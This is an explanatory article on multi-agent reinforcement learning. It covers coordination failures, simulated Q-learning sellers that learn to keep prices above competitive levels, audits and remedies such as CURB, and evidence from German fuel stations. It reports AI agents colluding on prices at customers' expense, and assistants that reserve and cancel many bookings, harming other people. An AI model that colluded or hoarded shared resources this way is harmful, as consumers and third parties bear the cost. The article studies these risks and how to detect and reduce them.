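# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in live systems: collisions, collusion and other unsafe joint behaviour

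## How several learning agents produce one joint behaviour

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn while acting in a shared environment. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that score well. The standard theory assumes a single learning program in an environment with fixed rules. But much of the environment of a warehouse robot, self-driving car or trading program consists of other programs, some of which are also learning.

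The group's behaviour depends on all its members at once. Engineers design and train each program, but usually nobody designs their combined behaviour, which is what blocks a street or raises a price. Researchers describe this behaviour with a small set of terms, half from reinforcement learning and half from game theory.

### Agents, policies and games

An agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it, and is trained or built to score well on some objective. Agent i is any one of a group of n agents. Its policy πᵢ is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, and πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is the probability that it takes action aᵢ in state s. Its reward is the score it receives after each step, rᵢ = Rᵢ(s, a), where a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists the actions of all the agents. Most of the trouble arises because agent i chooses only its own action, but its reward depends on all of them.

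The field's standard model is the Markov game, which Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) prefer to call a "stochastic game" in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A Markov game G = (I, S, {Aᵢ}, {Rᵢ}, T, μ) consists of a set of agents I, a set of states S, a set of actions Aᵢ and a reward function Rᵢ for each agent, a rule T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state, and a starting distribution μ. For two robots at opposite ends of a narrow warehouse aisle, the state is their positions. Each robot can advance or wait, and if both advance, the next state is a jam. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the current actions. The model reduces to the ordinary decision problem of reinforcement learning if there is only one agent, and to a payoff table if there is only one state. A more general version covers agents that each see only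 part of the state, as on a real street.

The agents' policies form the joint policy, π = (π₁, …, πₙ). In a given game, the joint policy determines the probability of every outcome, and therefore the total reward Uᵢ(π) that agent i can expect over time. Agent i's policy is a best response if it maximises this expected reward given the other agents' policies: πᵢ ∈ argmax Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ), where the maximum is over agent i's possible policies πᵢ′, and π₋ᵢ is the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy π* in which every agent's policy is a best response, so Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π*) for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ′.

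Equilibrium means only that no agent gains by changing its policy alone. A game can have several equilibria, some of them worse for every agent than others. Albrecht and colleagues warn that learning an equilibrium does not necessarily maximise the agents' returns.

### Three ways to train a group

The most direct way to get sensible joint behaviour is to train one central controller that chooses every agent's action. This works for small groups under one owner, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions. The controller also needs fast, reliable communication with every agent. So developers usually give each agent its own policy, and must then choose how to train these policies.

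In independent learning, each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied a simple version in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. The agent keeps an estimate Q of the reward from each of its actions. After each try, it moves the estimate for that action a little towards the reward r it received: Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where α is a small step size. Independent learning needs little memory. In an example from Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, seven agents with six actions each store 42 values per state in total, while a learner that tracks every combination of actions needs 6⁷, or 279,936. An agent can also learn this way without the others' agreement, which makes independent learning the natural model for competing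 firms.

Self-play trains an agent against or alongside copies of itself. It suits two-player games such as chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium policy in such a game guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent, so it matters little that the agent trained with a copy. Cooperative tasks have no such guarantee. When there are several equally good ways to coordinate, the copies can settle on one that fails with partners trained elsewhere (see the robotaxi case).

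The third arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach for cooperative tasks. During training, a component called a critic can use the full state and every agent's actions, which it scores with a function Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), and the policies learn from those scores. At deployment the critic is removed, and each agent chooses its actions from its own observation oᵢ alone, using its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ). According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training typically takes place in a simulator, where the central information is available.

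That last method needs someone with the right to see and train all the agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, notes that the shared infrastructure may be infeasible where systems are fully distributed or privacy matters. Rival companies also won't share their agents' policies with each other.

### Why the environment shifts

Suppose agent i learns independently. From its point of view, the chance that action aᵢ leads from state s to state s′ is

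Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do. The physical rule T stays fixed. The factor π₋ᵢ does not, because the others are learning, and so the same action in the same state can pay well in the morning and badly in the afternoon although nothing in the world has changed except someone else's policy. The technical name is non-stationarity. Single-agent methods come with proofs that their estimates converge, and most of those proofs assume a fixed P. With several learners the assumption fails, and the guarantee goes with it.

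Exploration makes this worse. Every agent must occasionally try actions that seem inferior, and to its partners these trials look like noise or a change of policy. Matignon and colleagues point out that if each agent explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of n agents is exploring at a given moment is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 5%, that is about 40% for ten agents and over 99% for a hundred.

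Training arrangements cope with this non-stationarity to different degrees. Plain independent learners usually only explore less over time. Matignon and colleagues also review variants that give bad results less weight than good ones, or ignore them, because a partner's exploration may have caused them. In self-play, the partner changes as fast as the learner. A central critic helps more because it receives the other agents' actions as input and can distinguish a teammate's exploration from a change in the world, though its estimates of future reward still depend on policies that keep changing. Freezing all the policies after training makes the environment stationary again, but in a live system this lasts only until one of the owners updates an agent.

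### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier devised a small game that shows how these shifts can affect learning agents even when their interests don't conflict. Agents A and B each repeatedly choose one of three actions, without seeing the payoff table in advance. Both receive the same reward, which is the number in the table for their pair of actions.

| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
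| B plays b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best cell is the 11. Both the 11 and the 7 are Nash equilibria, because an agent that moves alone from either cell ends up worse off.

In the experiment, the learners began by choosing almost at random and grew steadily more selective. Against a partner who picks each action a third of the time, B's action b0 averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, while b1 averages −5.7 and b2 averages 1.7. For A, the corresponding figures are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. So the action that can lead to 11 looks bad to both agents, and the one that never gives a negative payoff looks best. These averages are accurate for a partner who plays at random, but both agents soon stop doing so.

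As exploration fades, both agents drift to their third actions and meet at (a2, b2), which pays 5. This is not an equilibrium, because B can earn 6 from b1 when A plays a2. B finds this out through occasional trials of b1 and switches once A explores rarely enough. If A explores a fraction e of the time, split evenly between a0 and a1, then b1 is worth 6 − 17.5e to B and b2 is worth 5 − 5e, so b1 is better only when e is below 8%. Once B plays b1, A can earn 7 from a1 instead of 6 from a2. By the same calculation, A switches once B explores less than about 5% of the time. The agents then stay at (a1, b1).

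Four more points of reward are available, but neither agent can reach them by itself. If A tries a0 while B stays on b1, or B tries b0 while A stays on a1, both lose 30. If A began to mix a0 and a1, it would have to play a0 nearly three times in four before b0 became B's best reply.

Claus and Boutilier also tested better-informed agents, called "joint-action learners", which observe the partner's actions and estimate the value of every cell. Such a learner can estimate the payoff of 11 well and still not choose the action that could lead to it, because it weights each cell by how often the partner has played the matching action. Both designs converge to some equilibrium provided that exploration fades suitably, but the proof does not show that it will be the best one.

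Matignon and colleagues later ran plain independent learners on the climbing game 500 times, with exploration settings tuned for the purpose, and the pair reached the payoff of 11 in 16% of trials. An "optimistic" variant, which raises its estimates after good results and ignores bad ones, reached it every time. This variant treats every penalty as the result of a partner's exploration. When the researchers made some of the payoffs random, so that part of the variation came from the game itself, its success rate fell to 7%. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game as a test and observes that many algorithms get stuck at the safer equilibria.

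A nine-cell table is much simpler than a highway, so I don't expect its percentages to carry over, but the mechanism needs only a shared reward, accurate estimates, and a sequence of changes that each benefit the agent making them. No component is broken, and an engineer who inspected either agent would find it playing a best response to the other.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify the failures of agent groups by whether the agents have the same objective and whether people want them to cooperate.

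Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective. For example, drivers can safely use either side of the road as long as they all choose the same one. The stalemate at 7 in the climbing game also counts, since the definition measures miscoordination by how far the agents fall short of the best they could do together. When agents can communicate, they can often solve the problem by having one announce its move and the rest follow, and because they share a goal, none has a reason to lie. This solution doesn't work when there is no time or channel for an announcement, which is common in traffic.

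Conflict arises when agents' objectives differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly than ordinary speech does, for any outcome in such a setting that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. For example, an automated assistant might serve its user well by reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that the user can decide later. If everyone's assistant does this, the restaurants look full but are half empty. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard simple example. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −5. Each agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

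Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as two shops keeping their prices high at their customers' expense. The shops' payoffs can have the same structure as those in the prisoner's dilemma, with "cooperating" meaning keeping prices high, but the public is better off when the shops fail to cooperate. Whether cooperation counts as collusion therefore depends on who else is affected as well as on the game between the agents. It does not depend on messages or intentions. Hammond and colleagues remark that it may be hard to speak of intent at all for simple algorithms, and simulated sellers can learn to charge high prices without communicating.

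Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' own objectives favour the bad outcome and more skilled agents may reach it more reliably. This seems right to me as a default, although more capable agents are also better able to negotiate their way out of a conflict.

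### Testing agents one at a time

All three failures are properties of the joint policy π. A test of one agent runs its policy πᵢ against a stand-in for the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ, such as an empty road, a scripted rival or a recording of past traffic. Even a correct result can fail to show whether the joint behaviour will be safe, because the deployed agent will face a different π₋ᵢ.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination by fine-tuning two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different rules for making way for emergency vehicles. One copy learned the American rule (pull over to the right) and the other learned the Indian rule (pull over to the left). Either rule works where everyone follows it. When the two models were put together in simulated scenes, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models without this training.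 This was a simulation with language models and involved no reinforcement learning on the road, and forty runs is a small sample, but the gap is large and the conflicting rules readily explain it.

Single-agent tests can also miss conflict because the agent under test does what its owner asked. An assistant that books six restaurants and cancels five gets a perfect score for service. The harm appears only when many assistants do this, and it falls mostly on other people. These tests miss collusion because an agent alone in a market has nobody to collude with. A tester can add a rival with a fixed price, but that rival doesn't react to the agent, and sellers keep prices high by reacting to each other.

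Hammond and colleagues call for testing the agents together and checking how well such simulations match real deployments. Most of the nine cases include some form of joint testing, but it is difficult to do thoroughly. Five companies with four software versions each can produce 4⁵, or 1,024, different joint policies, even before testers vary conditions such as the weather, and a single update makes some of the results obsolete. The companies would also have to share systems that they regard as commercial secrets. Single-agent tests are still useful for finding faults that are dangerous whatever the other agents do, such as a car that cannot brake, but they do not test joint behaviour.

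### Who owns the agents, and who trained them

Ownership determines who could run a joint test or retrain the group after a bad result, and it differs a good deal across the nine cases.

One project built the hundred cruise controllers that drove on a highway. Teams of mobile robots or drones also tend to have a single owner, who can train them together in simulation before deploying them. A robotaxi company controls its whole fleet, but the fleet shares the street with human drivers and possibly a competitor's cars, and no one trains the fleet together with them.

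In the markets, the agents work for rival fuel stations, advertisers or electricity producers, each pursuing its own profit, and nobody trains them as a team. One group of researchers runs all the simulated sellers, which learn at the same time, but each learns only from its own profit, to imitate separate firms. Language-model agents that run competing shops are also rivals, although they may be copies of one model or come from developers who trained them without considering each other's agents.

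Mobile phone networks fall in between. A single operator is responsible for the network, but its control programs can come from several suppliers, each of which trained or tuned its program separately. Language-model agents that share a codebase or an office system may work for one owner or several, and they often interact for the first time during live use.

If one owner controls all the agents, it can retrain them all after finding a bad joint policy. Rival owners generally cannot, and when the risk is collusion they should not try, because tuning their pricing programs together would itself be the collusion that the test was meant to detect.

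## Simulated sellers that learn to keep prices high

The best-known demonstration that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating is a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Pairs of independent learners set prices against each other until their behaviour stopped changing, and the prices almost always settled above the competitive level. Other researchers have since reproduced the high prices, but there is disagreement about the cause. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish each other's price cuts. A re-examination in October 2026 found that punishment explains much less than it seemed to. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because removing punishment helps only if punishment is keeping prices high.

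### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In each round of the simulation, two sellers choose their prices at the same time, and customers buy from either seller or from neither. Seller i, charging pᵢ, sells the quantity

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/μ) / (e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1).

The 2 is the quality of both products, the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing, and μ = 0.25 controls how strongly customers respond to price differences. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so the seller's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is about 1.473, and each seller earns 0.223. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925 and earn 0.337 on each. Two separate sellers have a reason to leave that price, because a seller that cut to about 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.925 would earn 0.41.

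Calvano and colleagues allowed 15 prices, evenly spaced from 1.43 to 1.97. A seller remembers only the two prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. It keeps an estimate for each price in each state, which makes 3,375 estimates. After charging price p in state s, earning profit π and arriving in state s′, it updates one of them:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)],

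where the maximum is over the 15 prices p′ available next. This is Q-learning. The learners in the climbing game counted only the immediate reward, but this rule adds the value of the state that follows, so a seller can learn that a profitable price cut leads to poor rounds afterwards. In the runs that the researchers studied most closely, the step size α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ, which sets the weight of future profit, was 0.95.

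Each seller also explores, picking a random price in round t with probability e^(−βt), where β is 0.000004. That probability is 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. A session ended once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

The usual measure of the outcome is a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

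index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473).

The 2026 replication had an average price index of 0.668, which corresponds to a price of 1.473 + 0.668 × 0.452, or about 1.775. Calvano and colleagues applied the same scale to profits and got 0.85. The two results are close when both are measured by profit. If both sellers charge 1.775, the demand formula gives each a profit of 0.322, which is (0.322 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or 0.87, on the profit scale. Profits rise steeply just above the competitive price and flatten out near the monopoly price, so sellers who raise prices two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level get most of the extra profit.

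The pairs reached this level in different ways. In 28% of sessions both sellers charged the same constant price, and in 37% they charged different constant prices. The rest ended in repeating cycles, mostly of two rounds.

### The forced price cut

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing departures from it. Prices can also be high because programs have failed to find their best policy. Calvano and colleagues expected such programs to matter less, because their owners would soon replace them.

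The researchers first checked whether prices fell when punishment couldn't work. Punishment does little to deter sellers that give little weight to future profits, and the profit index fell from about 85% to 16% when the researchers lowered that weight, δ, to 0.35. Sellers without memory, which cannot react to a price cut, also ended near the competitive level. For comparison, the index would be about 12% if both sellers chose the lowest available price above the competitive one.

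The paper became famous for what economists call an impulse-response test. The researchers took a trained pair and forced one seller to undercut for a single round, at the price that would earn it most in that round. It returned to its learned policy in the next round, while the other seller followed its own throughout. The other seller responded by cutting its price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and then both prices climbed back to where they had been, in most cases within five to seven rounds. Undercutting lost the first seller money in more than 95% of cases.

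Two details suggested that the sellers were doing more than drifting back to their earlier prices after a forced cut. When the cut was small, both sellers went below the reduced price in the next round, whereas a simple drift back would have raised prices immediately. The seller that had made the cut also kept its own price low in that round, as if anticipating its rival's response.

Calvano and colleagues also compared each learned policy with the best response to the rival's policy. In about half the sessions, both sellers played a best response in the states they visited, and the average seller lost only 0.2% of its profit by not playing one. The researchers concluded that even a clever opponent could gain very little from these programs once training was over.

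### An audit of 1,024 frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the simulation, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers for two million rounds each and then switched learning off. Forcing one seller in each pair to cut its price reproduced the published pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their old prices or price cycle.

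But the rival also cut its price when a seller was forced to charge the monopoly price for a round, which gives the rival extra customers. This happened in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, with the rival's price falling on average from 1.78 to about 1.51. Both prices then recovered. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same reaction in this environment. The price cut could still be punishment, since a cartel could in principle penalise any departure from the agreed price. That would be a strange rule, though, and according to Epivent and Lambin no documented human cartel has used it.

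A simpler explanation for the recovery is that most pairs have only one pattern of prices to return to. With learning off, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so prices must eventually enter a loop that repeats forever (a constant price is a loop of length one). In 914 of the pairs, or 89%, every state led to the same loop, so prices in those pairs will return to it after a cut, a rise or any other disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had measured almost the same thing. In 92% of their sessions, every state led back to the long-run prices, which they read as a sign that the sellers systematically resume cooperation.

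To find out how much of this was due to training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and repeated the forced cut. The random pairs returned to their starting prices in 70% of trials, taking 14 rounds on average, while the trained pairs returned in 99% of trials, taking 5. Training therefore has some effect, but because pairs that have learned nothing usually return too, the return itself is poor evidence of a threat.

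The trained sellers also did badly against a rival that actually punished price cuts. The researchers scripted this rival to start at a cooperative price and switch permanently to the competitive price after the first cut. Of 2,048 trained sellers, 1,577 undercut it within four rounds and so permanently lost the high prices. The researchers could write working punishment rules into the same 225 states by hand, so the format of the tables was not the obstacle.

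The most direct challenge to the deterrence reading comes from calculating a seller's best response to its partner. If the partner's policy is frozen, this is an ordinary single-agent problem that a computer can solve exactly. Cutting the price for one round and then returning to the old policy lost money in 92% of pairs, with an average gain of 0.035 in the first round and an average loss of 0.208 afterwards. The best policy, however, raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Undercutting a rival that always charged 1.775 would raise profit by only about 10%, so the best policies presumably also push the partner's prices up. Only one pair in the population had both sellers playing a best response.

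This seems to conflict with the 0.2% loss that Calvano and colleagues reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check tested only whether a seller could gain by changing one price in a state that the pair normally visits. That check can miss a plan that leaves those states and keeps deviating. The length of training also matters. In five pairs trained under the original stopping rule, the best plan raised profit by 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the gain is far larger than 0.2%.

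The rival's reaction deters a seller that cuts its price once and then carries on as before, but not one that has worked out the rival's whole policy. A Q-learner that explores by occasionally picking a random price mostly experiences the first kind of deviation, so the reaction may well have helped to keep prices up during training even though it falls short of an enforceable threat.

### Pairing sellers with strangers

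Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then ran a re-matching test, in which they randomly paired sellers from different training runs 2,000 times with learning turned off. The price index fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134, which puts the average price at about 1.53. Prices were below the competitive level in 7.4% of the new pairs. The index was about the same, at 0.138, when the two sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

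Each seller had evidently learned its part in a convention that worked only with the partner from its own training run, rather than a general way of colluding. Researchers see similar failures when they apply this test, which they call cross-play, to agents trained for cooperative tasks. Eschenbaum and colleagues had earlier found that sellers choosing from 20 prices also returned to competitive play on average after re-matching.

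Changing a seller's partner breaks up a high-price arrangement for good only if the policies stay frozen. If the sellers keep learning, the disruption lasts only some tens of thousands of rounds, so re-matching should not reassure a regulator very much. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their own sellers but left learning on, the profit index dropped from 85% to about 20% and then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, although at a somewhat lower profit.

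### High prices without threats

If punishment does not fully explain the high prices, the sellers may also be missing better policies because they stop exploring. As exploration fades, a pair of sellers visits fewer and fewer states, and its estimates for the rest stay at their starting values or depend on a handful of visits. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied short-sighted learners that update all their estimates in every round, using the profit that each price would have earned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that prices fall to the competitive level with this kind of updating. This suggests that prices could stay high because the sellers never properly evaluated the alternatives.

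Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found further evidence of this when they kept the training time fixed and increased the number of available prices, which spreads the same exploration over many more states. The price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues also saw a decline, but a smaller one. With 100 prices, their sellers still made 70% of the possible extra profit. The two experiments used different indices and training schedules, so only the direction of the change is comparable.

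Banchio and Mantegazza propose a different mechanism, which they call "spontaneous coupling". Two sellers that learn at the same time make correlated errors, because each one's profit depends on both prices. If their prices tend to rise and fall together, each seller judges the high price mostly from rounds in which its rival also charged a high price, and the low price mostly from rounds in which its rival charged a low one. The high price therefore looks better than it would to a seller changing its price alone. This effect doesn't require the sellers to have memory or to react to each other's last price. Banchio and Mantegazza studied learners with only two actions. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) note in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that the effect appears when learning is slow enough and can vanish under other learning rates.

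Baek and colleagues study much simpler software that does not use Q-learning. Each seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, ignores its rivals' prices, and charges the price that the line predicts will be most profitable. Omitting rivals' prices can bias the seller's estimate of how its own price affects demand. For example, suppose a seller's demand is 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price, and there are no costs. The competitive price is 2.5/1.6, or about 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08. If the two prices always move together, raising the price by 1 appears in each seller's data to reduce demand by only 0.6, because the rival's simultaneous increase sends some customers back. The seller fits the line 2.5 − 0.6p, whose most profitable price is 2.5/(2 × 0.6), or about 2.08. It therefore charges the joint monopoly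 price while modelling the market as if it had no rivals.

Real prices aren't perfectly correlated, but Baek and colleagues prove that the necessary correlation can arise by itself. Their sellers start by setting prices randomly and independently. If these starting prices are similar across sellers and all above or all below the competitive price, the sellers then adjust in the same direction and the correlation persists. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible combinations of average starting prices lead to high prices. Simulations of the Boston rental market, using demand estimated from real data, also produced high rents.

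*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) reaches a less worrying conclusion about the same kind of software. In its model, sellers add random variation to their prices. Prices converge to the competitive level if this variation persists, but if it fades too quickly, they can end up almost anywhere between the competitive and the collusive price, or remain unsettled. Wu and Zeevi also show that a seller that includes its rivals' prices in its demand model earns strictly more than one that leaves them out. A firm that notices this has a reason to switch, and once all firms have switched, prices are competitive. It seems unlikely that every firm would notice, though, because rivals' prices can be costly to collect and a model without them looks reasonable when a firm checks it against its own sales.

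Different programs can have different explanations, and more than one may apply to the same program. For the Q-learners, the audit results best fit a combination in which the rival's reaction makes isolated price cuts unprofitable and exploration ends before either seller finds the more complicated plans that would be profitable.

### CURB, a penalty on reacting to price cuts

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, designed a remedy, CURB, on the assumption that sellers do punish each other. During training, CURB reduces a seller's reward if its prices after a rival's defection differ from its prices after cooperation.

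The measure of this difference is the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |π(p | rival defected) − π(p | rival cooperated)|,

where π is the seller's policy and the sum runs over all its prices. It is 0 if the seller behaves identically in both cases and 1 if it never charges the same price in both. For example, a seller might charge 1.78 nine times in ten after cooperation and 1.54 the rest of the time, with the proportions reversed after a defection. The distance is then ½(0.8 + 0.8), or 0.8. The training reward becomes profit − λ·TV, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. In the pricing experiments, a rival counts as having defected if its last price was below the median of its recent prices.

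The theory behind CURB concerns what the economist Dilip Abreu called a "simple penal code". This is an equilibrium with a normal path of play and, for each player, a punishment path that starts if that player deviates. A threat can only deter if it makes the deviator worse off, and it can only do that if the punisher visibly changes its behaviour. Sivachandran and Paleja turn this into a minimum distance,

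ε* = (1 − δ)Δ* / (r_max − r_min),

where Δ* is the future profit that the deviator would lose and r_max − r_min is the gap between the highest and lowest possible profit in a round. They then prove that if λ is larger than (r_max − r_min)/(ε* − 2η), no simple penal code with real punishment can be a stable end point of the learning process. Here η is the error rate in classifying the rival's moves, which must be below ε*/2.

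The guarantee covers two sellers whose learned policies depend only on a limited record of past play. It does not ensure that training will converge, or that prices will be competitive if it does. Two sellers that always charge the monopoly price, whatever the other does, incur no penalty, so CURB has a second component, "belief injection", for which there is no proof. Every 100 rounds, the system adds five invented experiences to each seller's training in which the seller undercuts its rival and nothing bad happens.

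In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the profit index averaged 0.88 over 20 runs without CURB. With CURB and λ at 0.2, it averaged 0.003, and both prices were within 0.002 of the competitive price. A λ of 0.1 helped only partly, and 0.05 did almost nothing. At a λ of 0.5, CURB also brought the index close to zero in a market with three sellers and in one where firms choose quantities instead of prices. In a test of sellers trained with the penalty alone, one seller was forced to cut its price, and its rival no longer reacted.

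Sivachandran and Paleja compared CURB with two platform rules that decide which seller customers see, based on current or past prices. One rule left an index of 0.07 and the other 0.04. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules because the researchers removed them before measuring the result, and a real platform would keep them in force.

The theorem does not cover the successful runs because their λ was too small. Since ε* cannot exceed 1, the required λ is at least the gap between the highest and lowest profit. In this market, that gap is about one monopoly profit per round, based on the demand formula. The experiments measured rewards in the same unit and never used a λ above 0.5. With a realistic ε*, the required λ would be many times larger.

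A more basic problem is that ordinary Q-learners rarely seem to arrive at the kind of collusion that Sivachandran and Paleja prove cannot survive CURB. Their proof assumes that the sellers follow a simple penal code, which is an equilibrium, so neither seller can have a better policy available. Among the 1,024 pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained without any intervention, all but one contained a seller with a better policy available. Sivachandran and Paleja base their assumption on the forced-cut results from 2020, which the audit reinterprets.

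Experiments with CURB's separate components offer some clues to why it brought prices down. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone reduced the index only partly, belief injection alone left it near the baseline, and the two together brought it almost to zero. The injected experiences supply evidence that undercutting can be profitable, which the sellers lose as exploration fades. Injection alone should have been enough if missing evidence were the only problem. It probably fails by itself because the rival still reacts, and real losses soon outweigh the invented gains. The penalty removes that reaction, whether or not the reaction was ever a credible threat.

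That makes CURB more useful than its theory suggests, at least for Q-learners. It would do little about programs that ignore their rivals' prices, such as the demand-fitting sellers, because those programs have no reaction to remove. The penalty may also discourage legitimate competition. A rival may cut its price because its costs have fallen, and in a competitive market other sellers often ought to follow. Costs never changed in these experiments, so the results do not show how much CURB would interfere with such price cuts. Few firms would adopt CURB without a legal requirement, because it lowers their profits. Regret audits (see the section on German fuel stations) do not depend on finding a threat.

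### More sellers and other learning methods

Adding sellers weakens collusion among Q-learners but does not end it. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, the profit index fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Part of the drop came from poorer learning, because each seller has to learn 3,375 estimates in a market of two, about 50,000 in a market of three and more than 750,000 in a market of four. With more exploration, three sellers reached nearly 75%. Collusion weakened more when one seller entered and left the market at random. The index then fell below 60%, and in many cases a price cut became profitable.

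Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the tables with soft actor-critic, a method that uses one neural network to choose prices and another to estimate their value. The networks can choose any price in a range, and they learn faster because experience with one price also changes the estimates for nearby ones. Frick ran them for about 50,000 rounds, whereas the Q-learners had needed about a million.

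The resulting prices were much lower. Across 100 runs, the profit index averaged about 30% with two sellers and 25% with three, and individual two-seller runs ranged from 10% to 60%. Sellers that chose prices at random would score 40%, so the average alone is not evidence of collusion. Frick used the forced-cut test to identify the runs that might be collusive.

A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 36% of the cases tested. But the share was 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Sellers have little to gain from cutting prices near a competitive equilibrium, so an unprofitable cut is informative only if the price is also high. Where a cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent, too small to give a learning program much of a signal.

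Some of the networks seem to have learned to respond more selectively than the tables did. In one run Frick examined in detail, a small price cut led back to the high price, but a large one left both sellers near the competitive price. Most of the audited Q-learning pairs could not behave like this, because all their states led to the same outcome. But Frick tested only simple deviations, the longest lasting five rounds. Frick did not calculate the best complete plan against each network or re-match networks from different runs, the two tests that most weakened the punishment account of Q-learning. The paper leaves re-matching to future work.

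A third learning method, proximal policy optimisation, raised the profit index above 80% in only about 5,000 rounds. Frick found that these sellers charged high prices whatever their rival did, so any competitor could have undercut them without provoking a price cut in response. Sivachandran and Paleja also tested CURB on a deep version of Q-learning, where it again substantially reduced the index. A later section covers reports of collusive behaviour among sellers run by language models.

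The time scale is still a problem for all the simulations in which programs learn from scratch. If sellers change their prices once an hour, a million rounds take more than a century and 50,000 take almost six years, whereas margins at German fuel stations rose over a couple of years. Firms could train their programs in a simulator first, but each program would then face a rival it hadn't trained with when it entered the market. The re-matching results suggest that it would start close to the competitive price and have to learn to collude again, at its owner's expense.

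## Pricing software at German fuel stations

The best-known evidence that pricing software can raise prices in a real market comes from German fuel stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that margins rose by 38% where the only two stations in a postcode both appeared to have adopted such software, but did not measurably change where only one had. These were real businesses, unlike the sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated. However, the researchers could not observe the software, so they could not tell whether it had learned its prices by trial and error or followed rules that a programmer wrote.

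### Inferring who adopted

Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the federal cartel office, and websites and navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers. Officials meant this to increase competition, but it also gives any pricing program almost complete data on rivals' prices. Assad and colleagues took the petrol prices of 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018 and subtracted taxes and the regional wholesale price. The remaining margin averaged 8.3 cents a litre on a pump price of €1.36.

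There was no public list of stations that used pricing software, so the researchers inferred adoption from prices. They measured how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival's change. For each measure, they tested every week in a long window as a possible break and kept the week in which behaviour before and after differed most clearly. Because a single measure can shift for many reasons, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the three measures had breaks within four weeks of each other.

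By this test, 3,323 stations were adopters. More than half of their breaks fell in the spring or summer of 2017, and a trade magazine reported that AI pricing software had become available in Germany that summer. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six a day to nine. Those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54. That is still slow for an automatic system, so some of the breaks may have had other causes.

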